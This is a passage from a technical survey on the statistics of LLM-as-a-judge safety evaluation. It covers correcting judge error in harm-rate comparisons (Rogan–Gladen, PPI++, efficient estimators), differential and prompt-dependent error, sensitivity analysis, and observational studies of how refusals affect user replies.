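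The judge's verdicts imply a benefit of 3.6 points that does not exist, although 96% of all the verdicts are correct. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the general point that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the two groups' average errors, and that overall accuracy does not reveal that difference.

Correcting both harm rates with a calibration set from the first variant makes the false benefit larger. The judge's J on that variant is 0.85, so the corrected rates are 10% and 5.8%, and the benefit grows from 3.6 points to 4.2. The corrected rates are both 10% only when each variant is corrected with its own error rates.

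*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) derives the same result for successive versions of an AI agent. Reusing the old version's calibration removes the shrinkage by J but divides the differential error by J. The paper adds that when two versions are close in quality, differential error makes up most of the error in the comparison. Safety comparisons will often be this close, because a developer who has already removed most harm is looking for small further gains.

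Two judges can disagree substantially about the size of a safety intervention's effect. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard to compare a reasoning model's responses before and after safety training, then checked the results with a second judge based on a DeepSeek model. Llama Guard had rated 252 pairs of responses as unsafe before training and safe after it. The second judge also rated the later response safe in 97.6% of these pairs, but it found the same change from unsafe to safe in only 57.9%, mostly because it rated the earlier response safe too.

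The paper treats the 97.6% as independent support for the reduction in harm. That figure supports a low harm rate after training, but the size of the reduction also depends on the rate before training, where the judges disagreed. Selecting pairs by Llama Guard's verdicts exaggerates the disagreement, and without human labels nobody can tell which judge was closer to the truth.

### Prediction-powered inference

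Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce their sampling error. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved an earlier version of the method by tuning how much weight the judge gets. For one variant's harm rate, the steps are:

1. Choose n of the variant's outputs at random and have people label them. Run the judge on these and on N further outputs.
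2. Calculate the share of the n outputs that people labelled harmful.
3. Subtract the judge's flag rate on the n labelled outputs from its flag rate on the N others.
4. Multiply that difference by a weight, λ, and add it to the share from step 2.

In symbols,

p̂ = Z̄ + λ(V̄_others − V̄_labelled).

For example, suppose people label 200 of a variant's 2,000 outputs and find 24 harmful, or 12%. The judge flags 30 of those 200 (15%), including 22 of the 24 harmful ones, and 243 of the other 1,800 (13.5%). The judge's rate is 1.5 points higher in the labelled sample, which suggests that the sample contains slightly more harm than the rest, so the estimate should come down. With λ at 0.7, it becomes 12% − 0.7 × 1.5 points, or about 11%.

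Both groups are random samples from the same variant, so the judge's flag rate has the same expected value in each, and the difference in step 3 averages zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the judge is. A judge that flagged every output would not change the estimate, because both flag rates would be 100%.

The best weight is

λ = Cov(Z, V)/[(1 + n/N) Var(V)],

which the developer estimates from the data. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives the original method. As the judge gets worse, the covariance falls towards zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction does the opposite, because dividing by a small J magnifies every sampling error.

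The table gives the standard errors for 2,000 outputs with 200 random human labels, when the true harm rate is 10%, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from the same variant | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.8 |
| PPI++, best λ | 1.5 |

Rogan–Gladen gains nothing from the judge here, while PPI++ gets about the same precision as 400 human labels would give alone.

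To compare two variants, the developer repeats the procedure for the second variant with its own labels, then subtracts one estimated harm rate from the other. If both variants answered the same prompts, Fiedler recommends a bootstrap, which resamples the prompts many times, keeping each prompt's two outputs together, and recalculates the difference each time.

### The efficient estimator

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* examines how precise any method can be with this kind of data. The most precise estimator replaces each verdict with the estimated probability of harm given that verdict, μ̂(V), and averages these probabilities over all outputs. It then adds the average of Z − μ̂(V) over the labelled outputs, which corrects for error in μ̂.

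In the example with 200 labels, 22 of the 30 flagged outputs were harmful (73%), and so were 2 of the 170 others (1.2%). The judge flagged 13.65% of all 2,000 outputs, so the estimate is

0.1365 × 73.3% + 0.8635 × 1.2% = 11.0%.

The correction term is exactly zero because μ̂ comes from the same 200 labels. PPI++ gave almost the same answer, and the paper proves that the two methods are equivalent in large samples when labels and verdicts are yes-or-no. With only two verdicts, a straight line can pass through both probabilities, and choosing the best λ amounts to finding its slope. The paper also proves that the original prediction-powered method is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen for an imperfect judge, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under study.

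In simulations with 2,000 outputs and judges that were 60% to 80% accurate, the efficient estimator and PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those from the original method. At 60% accuracy, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient estimator and PPI++. The paper then used votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each calibration set had fewer than 50 votes. The gap would be smaller for a harm judge with a J near 0.9.

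The two methods differ when the judge gives grades. If outputs graded 3 are much worse than those graded 2, but those graded 2 are only slightly worse than those graded 1, a single λ cannot describe the pattern. The efficient estimator can fit a separate average severity for each grade, which gives narrower intervals. Both methods remain unbiased in large samples.

Rare harm is hard to measure with any of these methods. If a variant's true harm rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 200 outputs will contain one harmful output on average. The paper's general formula allows the developer to label a larger share of the flagged outputs and weight each label by one over its chance of selection. The sample must still include some outputs that the judge passed, or it would contain none of the harm that the judge missed.

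### Why sharing a calibration set is risky

Labels cost money, so a developer may want to label one variant's outputs and reuse the results for the next. PPI++ does not allow this. Suppose an intervention cuts harm from 10% to 5%, the judge has a J of 0.85 on both variants, and people label only outputs from the variant without it. The second variant's measured rate is 4.25 points lower, and with the best weight for the first variant, 0.59, its estimated harm rate is

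10% − 0.59 × 4.25 points = 7.5%.

The estimate misses half the benefit. In general, its expected value is p₀ + λJ(p₁ − p₀), which equals p₁ only if λ is 1/J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this weight is exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so any method that shares calibration this way must divide by J.

The division is harmless if the error rates really are equal. If they are not, the corrected rate for the variant without its own labels has a bias of

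[p·ΔSe − (1 − p)·ΔSp]/J,

where p is that variant's true harm rate, ΔSe and ΔSp are its sensitivity and specificity minus those of the labelled variant, and J belongs to the labelled variant. At a harm rate of 10%, a gap of one point in specificity causes nine times as much bias as a gap of one point in sensitivity.

Fiedler proposes that developers report J and the difference in J between variants, ΔJ, as warning signs. When harm is rare, ΔJ can be zero even though the judge's errors create a false benefit. In the example with no true benefit, lowering the second variant's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.86 would give both variants a J of 0.85, but the judge's verdicts would still show a benefit of 4 points. Developers should therefore compare specificity and sensitivity separately. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both.

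Fiedler's simulations compare two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model, the shared correction became more biased as the gap in J between the models widened. Once the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected verdicts. PPI++ with labels from each model stayed close to the correct coverage throughout.

Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The test measured correct answers rather than harm, but the true difference is known from the answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the correct answer, with the final answer removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's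 answers, while PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between Gemma 3's and Qwen's answers.

The table gives the difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | J for Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | True | Raw verdicts | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
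| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The raw verdicts therefore ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error larger. The 95% interval after the shared correction ran from −49.3 to −19.4 points, so a developer would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections, which used twice as many labels, gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

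PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points narrowly excluded the true value. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimate was similar, at +13.7 points. This agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates used the same split of questions, so an unrepresentative calibration set would have affected both.

The maths results show that the shared correction can mislead even when the confidence interval for ΔJ includes zero. It produced a clear advantage for Qwen when the models were practically equal. In law, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by 39 points, and the raw difference between them was almost exactly right only because these errors cancelled.

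Two models from different companies may differ more than two variants of one model, and the J of 0.87 in the GPT-4o-mini example is far higher than any in this study. But three of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had a J between 0.02 and 0.18 on its difficult outputs. With a J of 0.18, a shared correction would multiply any mismatch by more than five.

### How the assumptions compare with those of corrected scores

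The Rogan–Gladen correction is itself a corrected score. Replace each verdict with

V* = (V + Sp − 1)/J.

If the output is harmful, V averages Se, so V* averages (Se + Sp − 1)/J = 1. If it is harmless, V averages 1 − Sp, so V* averages 0. The expected value of V* given the true label is therefore the true label, which makes V* − p a corrected score for the estimating function Z − p. This method differs from that of Richardson and colleagues in its error model, which has two misclassification rates instead of one error variance.

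PPI++ measures the average effect of the judge's errors on each variant's own outputs, so it needs no model of those errors. It does not correct the verdict on any single output in expectation.

| Method | What must be true | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score for additive error | The error is classical, with a known variance | None, if the variance is known |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Sensitivity and specificity are the same for both variants | Labels from one variant |
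| Rogan–Gladen, separate | Each calibration set gives the right error rates for its variant | Labels from both variants |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | The labelled outputs are a random sample of each variant's outputs | Labels from both variants |

A developer can guarantee the assumption behind PPI++ by choosing at random which outputs to label, but nobody can guarantee that a judge has classical error or treats two variants alike. However, the labels apply only to the variants and prompts they were sampled from, so a new variant or set of prompts needs new labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when the calibration and test data had different true rates, while the prediction-powered method did not. But the simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity in both data sets, and they acknowledge that response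 length, style or prompt type could make these differ in practice.

All of these corrections for verdicts treat the human label as the truth, and they correct error in an outcome, not in an exposure. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend PPI++ to regression coefficients, but the machine's prediction still substitutes for the outcome.

Edwards and colleagues show that, with confounded logs, if the judge's error rates don't depend on the prompt features, the analyst can first weight the data to balance these features and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the weighted rates. If the error rates depend on these features, the analyst needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each kind of prompt.

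## What error that depends on the prompt does to the estimate

Corrected score estimation assumes that a judge's error has nothing to do with the prompt, and real judges often break that assumption. The damage may be nil or severe, depending on whether the score is the outcome or the exposure and on whether the judge treats both variants alike. To keep these cases apart, write the score as

W = H + b(L) + d(L, T) + e,

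where e is classical noise. The term b(L) is the judge's average error on prompts with features L when the variant without the intervention answers. The term d(L, T) is the extra average error on outputs from the variant with the intervention, so it is zero when T = 0. For example, a judge that scores all outputs about propaganda 10 points too low has b = −10 for that category. If it also scores the safer variant's outputs another 3 points too low, d = −3.

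The derivations for the outcome and exposure roles are original. They build on the proofs by Richardson and colleagues, who assume that b and d are both zero.

### When the score is the outcome

If both variants answer the same prompts, the average difference in scores is

E[W(1) − W(0)] = E[H(1) − H(0)] + E[d(L, 1)].

Both outputs for a prompt share the same error b(L), so it cancels when their scores are subtracted, even if it varies widely between prompts. A judge can therefore have a large error of this kind on propaganda prompts and still give an unbiased comparison. Randomly assigning prompts also removes b(L) on average, but b(L) then adds noise to the estimate.

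Only the average of d(L, 1) biases the estimate of the overall effect. If d(L, 1) is +2 for fraud and −2 for explosives, and the two categories are equally common, the overall estimate is right but the estimate for each category is off by two points.

In logged conversations, b(L) doesn't cancel without adjustment. Suppose propaganda makes up 40% of the prompts that reach the variant without the intervention and 10% of those that reach the variant with it. If b = −10 for propaganda, this error lowers the two average scores by 4 and 1 points, so the intervention looks 3 points worse than it is. Adjusting for harm category fixes this, because b is constant within a category. The analyst therefore needs to adjust for features that affect the judge as well as confounders. If a judge underrates harm in Swahili, language belongs in L even when it has no effect on true harmfulness.

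The term d is more dangerous. *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial* explains that it usually arises when the intervention changes a covariate related to the measurement error. In that trial, of breast cancer survivors, the error turned out to be nondifferential. For a harm judge, the covariate could be whether the output contains an apology. If an apology lowers the score by 5 points at the same true severity, and the intervention raises the share of outputs with an apology from 20% to 80%, then d = −5 × 0.6 = −3.

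Adding the apology to the regression removes this bias only if apologies are unrelated to true severity once T and L are in the model. They are usually related, because models apologise when they refuse, so the regression would attribute part of the real reduction in harm to the apologies.

Small errors can badly bias the estimate if they are correlated with T. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the bias in a regression on a single predictor as the covariance between the predictor and the error, divided by the predictor's variance. When the predictor is T, this is the difference between the judge's average errors on the two variants. They cite a simulation in which labels with 90% accuracy gave a coefficient off by roughly 30%, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

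*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* measured such a difference directly. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer recorded whether they made unsupported claims. The study compared two follow-up messages, one neutral and one expressing confidence in the model's knowledge. On 300 matched pairs of responses, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after the confident message, while a reference rater found 2.3 points more. The scorer's differential error was therefore 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. For another pair of messages, the scorer and the rater agreed closely (−16.3 and −16.7 points), so a judge that misleads on one comparison can still be reliable on another. The reference rater was a language model, so the 7.0 points measure disagreement between two automated judges.

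### When the score is the exposure

Suppose now that harmfulness is the cause of a later outcome Y, and that d is zero, so W = H + b(L) + e. The corrected score removes the noise e but treats H + b(L) as the true exposure. Among prompts with features L, the outputs for which H + b(L) equals h have a true severity of h − b(L). If their models fit, all three corrected estimators therefore trace

E[Y(h − b(L))]

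in place of E[Y(h)]. Each kind of prompt contributes its outcome at a different severity.

In the earlier example, half the prompts are risky and users send 15 − 3h further messages on average after a reply of severity h. If the judge scores every reply to a risky prompt one unit too low, those replies have a severity of h + 1 at a corrected score of h, and the estimated curve is 13.5 − 3h. The slope is right, but the curve is 1.5 messages too low everywhere. At severity 3, it predicts 4.5 messages instead of 6.

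The slope is unchanged because shifting a straight line sideways is the same as shifting it up or down, but the outcome model must be able to represent that shift. A separate intercept for each harm category is enough. If L is instead a continuous risk rating and b(L) is curved, a model that is linear in L leaves part of the judge's error unexplained, and the slope can be biased.

Slopes that differ between categories are also estimated correctly if each category has its own slope and intercept. But the comparison between categories is wrong. If each unit of harm reduces the number of messages by four after a risky prompt, the judge's error makes the prediction for risky prompts four messages too low at every severity, while the prediction for ordinary prompts is correct.

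Curved effects are less forgiving. Suppose the true curve is 15 − h² for both kinds of prompt. For risky prompts, the corrected analysis finds

15 − (h + 1)² = 14 − 2h − h².

The extra −2h looks like an interaction in which harm drives users away faster after risky prompts, but only the judge's scoring differs for those prompts. Averaged over the traffic, the estimated slope at h = 1 is −3, while the true slope is −2. The error would also blur a sharp threshold. If users left only once severity passed 3, even a perfect correction for noise would show two half-sized drops, at scores of 2 and 3.

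With human labels, the analyst can estimate b(L) by averaging W − H in each category, then subtract that average from every score in the category before applying the correction. In the example, adding one unit to the scores for risky prompts restores the curve 15 − 3h.

### When the noise varies between prompts

A judge's scores might be right on average for every kind of prompt but have more variable errors on some. For example, the error variance might be 0.2 for ordinary prompts and 0.8 for risky ones, with an average of 0.5.

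An unweighted linear regression needs only the average error variance, as with the multiplicative error in the simulations, because it sums the correction β_H σ² over all replies. The corrected slope is still −3. The average is not enough if the model has a separate slope for each category, because each slope needs the error variance for its own category.

Weighting fails more generally, because its correction for noise is no longer a simple sum. In the running example, using 0.5 for every reply gives a large-sample slope of −2.9 if the researcher fits one spread of severity to both kinds of prompt, and −3.3 if each kind gets its own spread. (These figures come from an original calculation with normal densities.) The errors are modest here, but they go in opposite directions, so the researcher cannot assume that the bias is conservative. The doubly robust version uses the same weights and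 has the same problem.

When σ²(L) is known, the researcher can correct for error that depends on the prompt by drawing each reply's imaginary error with the variance for its prompt. This works because the imaginary-error method handles each reply separately.

### Verdicts that are more accurate in some categories

For yes-or-no verdicts, the measured effect in each category is the true effect multiplied by that category's J. Suppose harm categories A and B contain equal numbers of prompts, and within each category the judge has the same error rates on both variants.

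| | Category A | Category B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| True effect (points) | −4 | −20 | −12 |
| Measured effect (points) | −3.6 | −6 | −4.8 |

The measured effect of −4.8 is less than half the true effect of −12. If each category contributed the same number of harmful outputs and the same number of harmless outputs to the calibration set, the estimate of J would be 0.6, and the corrected effect would be −4.8/0.6 = −8. Dividing each category's effect by its own J before averaging gives the correct −12.

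In general, the pooled correction has a bias of

Cov(J, Δ)/J̄,

where Δ is the true effect in a category, J̄ is the average J, and the covariance is over prompts. Here it is 2.4/0.6 = 4 points. (This derivation is also original.) The bias is zero if the judge's accuracy is unrelated to the size of the effect. If the judge were better where the intervention did more, with a J of 0.9 in category B and 0.3 in category A, the pooled correction would give −16 and overstate the benefit.

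J can differ this much between types of task. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average J of 0.41 on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena but 0.05 on the correctness of code. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* lists input-dependent error rates as an open problem for its methods.

Correcting within categories reduces precision, because dividing by 0.3 more than triples the sampling noise in category B. Suppose each category has 500 prompts for each variant, true harm falls from 8% to 4% in category A and from 30% to 10% in category B, and the judge's error rates are known exactly. The standard error is about 5.1 points for the within-category correction and 2.9 for the pooled one. Since the pooled estimate is also biased by 4 points, the two are about equally far from the truth on average. The within-category correction is more accurate with more prompts, but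 with fewer, a developer may do better to report the pooled figure with the likely direction of its bias.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides prompts and responses into strata and estimates a failure rate and the judge's error rates separately in each. To limit the noise, it restricts the error rates to ranges that the analyst considers plausible. This helps when a stratum has few labels, but the estimate can be biased if the true error rate lies outside the chosen range.

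### High accuracy does not prevent the bias

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, used a simulation to show that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. They generated 10,000 patient records with a yes-or-no adverse event, a drug assigned at random, and one other covariate. The drug's true logistic regression coefficient is 1.0. They replaced the true events with labels from three simulated annotators.

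| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips any label with probability 15% | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events with the drug and 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events with the drug and 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the true value. Its error rates are the same in both groups, so a single sensitivity and specificity would be enough to correct its estimate. The other two annotators are equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. In a safety comparison, the second row corresponds to a judge that misses more harm from the variant with the intervention than from the variant without it, which would exaggerate the benefit.

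Yang and Wang chose the error rates in their simulation to make the point, so it cannot show how often real judges behave this way. Their reanalysis of a school trial of a literacy programme provides some evidence. Trained graders had scored essays by pupils in first and second grade, and their scores gave an effect size of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models rescore the essays with the same rubric. The resulting estimates were all positive but smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35.

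The estimates suggest that at least some of the models scored the two groups of pupils differently. Noise could explain some of the shrinkage if the effect is in standard deviations of the score, as effect sizes usually are, because noise increases the standard deviation and makes the effect look smaller. But if noise were the only cause, the model that agreed best with the graders should have come closest to 0.44. Gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the graders' scores, 0.73, but the largest estimate came from Gemma-3-27B, whose correlation was 0.65.

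### Labelling outputs from every category and variant

Human labels are the only repair that deals with b and d directly. For a numerical score, the steps are:

1. Choose prompts at random within each harm category.
2. Have people rate both variants' outputs for each chosen prompt, without knowing which variant wrote which.
3. For each prompt, calculate the judge's error on each output and subtract one error from the other. The category average estimates d for that category.
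4. Subtract this estimate from the measured effect in the category, then average over categories in proportion to their share of the prompts.

Both outputs come from the same prompt, so b(L) cancels in step 3 and adds no noise to the estimate of d. Applying PPI++ to verdicts within each category and variant follows the same logic. Reusing one variant's labels for the other saves less labeling than it seems to, because even checking whether two models can share a calibration set requires labels for both, as Fiedler points out.

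The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* audited 300 matched pairs and estimated the differential error to within about 6 points either way. At the same error rates, narrowing this margin to 2 points would take roughly 2,500 pairs. The study also tried a method that used fewer labels, correcting each group's rate with separate error rates estimated from 48 responses per group. In one comparison with a reference effect of +7.0 points, the corrected estimate was +3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

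Labeling each category separately multiplies the cost. The same study calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, when the rates are around 20% to 30%, takes about 292 harmless responses per group. Anthropic's comparison for Claude Fable 5.1 covered 16 policy areas, so running this check in every area would take more than 9,000 labels. Many harm judges have lower false-positive rates, which would reduce that number, but a difference well below 10 points can still matter when the effect is only 5 points. A developer with a smaller budget should prioritize a precise estimate of the overall d and treat the category estimates as rough.

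### Calling the same judge repeatedly

Repeated calls to a judge are cheap, but they measure only how much its verdict varies from run to run, so they provide no information about b or d.

Errors that persist across calls also make a corrected score less effective when they come from features the analyst has not measured. In the running example, suppose 0.2 of the error variance of 0.5 changes between calls and the other 0.3 comes from a fixed error in the score of each reply, unrelated to the reply's severity or to the outcome. Repeated calls would give an error variance of 0.2, so the corrected slope would be −3/(1.5 − 0.2) = −2.3, which removes less than half of the attenuation.

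*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured how persistent errors are. Seven open models judged 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under each of three prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, among items with the same true label, then N calls carry as much information as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the balanced part of the test, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten calls were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent calls. No number of calls could have been worth more than 2. The task was to check answers against a reference, so the values for harm judges may differ.

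This correlation makes the standard way of estimating error rates without labels fail. A latent class model assumes that each item is either harmful or harmless, and infers the judge's error rates from how often it flags each item. The usual version treats the calls as independent, so ten identical verdicts count as proof of accuracy even though the judge may have made the same mistake ten times. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set, this version underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 31 points.

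The paper's beta-binomial model gives each item its own chance of being flagged, drawn from a distribution that depends on the true label and whose spread captures ρ. Apart from rare exceptions, the model needs at least five calls per item to separate ρ from the error rates. On the balanced data, its 95% intervals contained the true prevalence about 90% of the time. It did less well when errors were very persistent. In simulations with ten calls per item and error rates that summed to 25%, it underestimated the sum by 10 percentage points when ρ was 0.75 and by 19 when ρ was 0.90. Several of the real judges had values of ρ in that range.

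The model can let error rates vary with a measured feature of the item, such as difficulty, which helps with error that depends on the prompt. But its version for treatment effects assumes that error rates do not depend on T, so any differential error biases the estimated effect.

A few human labels help far more than extra calls. When the researchers revealed the true labels of 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 12.2 points to 2.7 in the settings where J was positive. This result looks better than it would in practice, because they used the true labels to balance the labelled items, which a developer could not do in advance.

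### Using a second judge as an instrument

A second judge can correct attenuation in the exposure role without any estimate of the error variance. The analyst regresses the first judge's score W₁ on the second judge's score W₂ and uses the predictions as the exposure. The slope, after adjusting for L, is

Cov(W₂, Y)/Cov(W₂, W₁) = β Var(H | L)/(Var(H | L) + Cov(e₁, e₂)),

where β is the true slope, e₁ and e₂ are the two errors within a kind of prompt, and both are unrelated to severity and the outcome. If the errors are independent, their covariance is zero and the slope is correct. A weakness that both judges have on a whole category drops out, because L absorbs b(L). A shared error on particular replies does not drop out. With a covariance of 0.3, the slope in the running example is −3/1.3 = −2.3, the same as with repeated calls, because either method mistakes the persistent part of the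 error for real severity.

The audits against human labels showed that judges miss many of the same harmful outputs, so their errors are probably not independent. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* nevertheless recommends measuring with models from the same family because they agree more. On 114 occupational tasks, the scores of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had a correlation of 0.77, while their correlations with GPT-4o-mini were 0.41 and 0.31.

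These three correlations allow a rough check that the paper does not make. If all three models had independent errors, Haiku's reliability would be

0.77 × 0.41/0.31 = 1.02,

which is impossible, since reliability cannot exceed 1. With so few tasks, chance could explain the excess. But it is also what one would expect if the two Claude models shared errors, which would make Sonnet a poor instrument for Haiku. A judge from another developer, with a different prompt, would be a safer choice even though the estimate would be less precise.

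For verdicts, the method fails even when the judges err independently. The covariance between two verdicts is J₁J₂p(1 − p), where p is the true harm rate, and the covariance between the second verdict and Y is βJ₂p(1 − p). Dividing the second covariance by the first gives the instrumental-variable estimate, β/J₁. If J₁ is 0.75, this estimate overstates the effect by a third, while the uncorrected slope understates it.

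A second judge does not protect against d when the judges' scores are the outcome. If both judges are too lenient toward apologies, they will agree on an exaggerated benefit.

### How large the error must be to erase the effect

Without labels from both variants, a developer can still ask how bad the differential error would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, give simple answers for both kinds of measurement. For a numerical score, the true effect is

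(measured effect − d)/g,

where d is now the average differential error and g is the rise in the judge's score for each unit of true severity. If g is 1, a differential error as large as the measured effect erases it.

Suppose an intervention lowers the average score on a ten-point scale by 0.6, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to −0.3. A d of −0.6 would account for the whole drop, and a d of −0.3 would move the upper end of the corrected interval to zero. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found shifts in ratings that would give a d between −0.15 and −0.65, depending on the judge, if an intervention made a third of outputs sound fearful. With the most sensitive judge, the change in tone alone could therefore produce the whole measured drop.

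For verdicts, VanderWeele and Li work with ratios. Let R be the measured harm rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it. If R is below 1 and the intervention does nothing, then either the judge's sensitivity or its false-positive rate must have fallen to at most R times its value without the intervention. In Anthropic's comparison, R is 0.47/5.33, or 0.088. If the system prompt had no effect on harm, the judge would have to be about 11 times less likely to flag an output with the same true label when the prompt is on. If the analyst believes this factor is at most 2, the true ratio is at most 0.18, so the system prompt removes at least 82% of harm.

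A factor of 11 between false-positive rates can be misleading when harm is rare, because the absolute difference may be small. If neither variant had produced any harmful output, false-positive rates of 5.33% and 0.47% would give exactly the measured result, a difference in specificity of less than 5 percentage points. The analyst should therefore look at the required error rates as well as their ratio.

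Smaller effects are much easier to explain away. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, thinking mode multiplied the measured share of unsafe answers by only 1.09. A judge 9% more likely to flag a thinking-mode answer than a non-thinking answer with the same true label could account for the whole increase. VanderWeele and Li note that differential error can explain away an effect at a lower strength than confounding can. A differential error of 1.1 is enough to explain away a risk ratio of 1.1, whereas an unmeasured confounder would need risk ratios of 1.43 with both the exposure and the outcome.

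Another check is to count how many reference labels would have to change to erase an effect. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, changing 7 of the 600 labels in the least favourable way would erase the 2.3-point effect, while erasing the 16.7-point effect would take 50. The study's two raters disagreed on 4.75% of labels, or about 28 in 600, so only the larger effect is safe from disagreements on that scale.

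When harmfulness is the exposure, the threat is error that depends on the outcome. VanderWeele and Li give the example of a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which low social support during pregnancy was associated with 1.51 times the odds of depression. The mothers reported their support and their depression at the same time, so depression could have affected how they reported support. Under some further conditions on the error rates, depression would have to change the odds of a given report by a factor of 1.51 to explain the association, but a factor of 1.03 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect.

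The same problem arises when the judge reads the user's later messages. In the running example, suppose harm had no effect on users, but each further message raised the judge's score by 0.1. If the number of messages had a variance of 4, the corrected regression would give an estimated effect of 0.1 × 4/(1 + 0.1² × 4) = 0.38 additional messages per unit of harm. Adjusting for the prompt would not help, because the error comes from what happened after the reply.

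## Observational studies that use a judge's label as the exposure

Researchers studying how a model's responses affect users usually have to work from existing logs, where confounding and judge error can both distort the result. A plain comparison corrects for neither. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, looks at conversations with Claude that a classifier flagged as potentially disempowering, for instance because they could distort the user's beliefs. It compares these conversations' share of thumbs-up ratings with the overall share, and notes that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

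### Refusals as a natural experiment

Kireyev's study of refusals does much more to address confounding. The verdict V is 1 if a judge labels the model's first response a refusal, and Y is 1 if the user then sends another message. The study covers 15 models in two public conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The logs date from April 2023 to July 2025, so none of the models is recent.

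The natural experiment comes from the randomness in a model's sampling. One prompt, which asks for a cartoon episode about hypnosis, appears in ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once, and it was random which conversation got the answer.

Comparing only near-identical prompts would discard most of the data, so the main estimate uses every conversation whose first prompt carries some risk according to OpenAI's moderation tool. It adjusts for the moderation score and for an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the prompt's content. From these features L, machine-learning models predict π(L), the chance of a refusal, and m₀(L), the chance that the user would reply to an answer. With p as the share of conversations labelled refusals, the average effect on the refused conversations is

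(1/n) Σ [V − π(L)]/[1 − π(L)] × [Y − m₀(L)]/p.

A refused conversation contributes the difference between what the user did and what the model predicts after an answer. Answered conversations correct errors in m₀, and they count for more if a refusal was likely. The estimator is doubly robust. (The paper's main text prints the formula for the average over all prompts, but its worked example uses the version for refused ones.)

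Kireyev analysed 19 combinations of model and traffic, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal significantly reduced the chance of a reply, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, it reduced the raw gap from 21 points to 3, because people who send risky prompts reply less often whatever the model does.

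The other six combinations showed no clear effect. The estimate for GPT-4.1-mini has a narrow interval, from −0.7 to +0.3 points, but the published figures imply that only 1% to 2% of these users would have replied to an answer, so refusals could hardly have lowered that rate. The estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo was +8.2 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2. Persistent users explain much of this increase, because 41% of their messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had refused.

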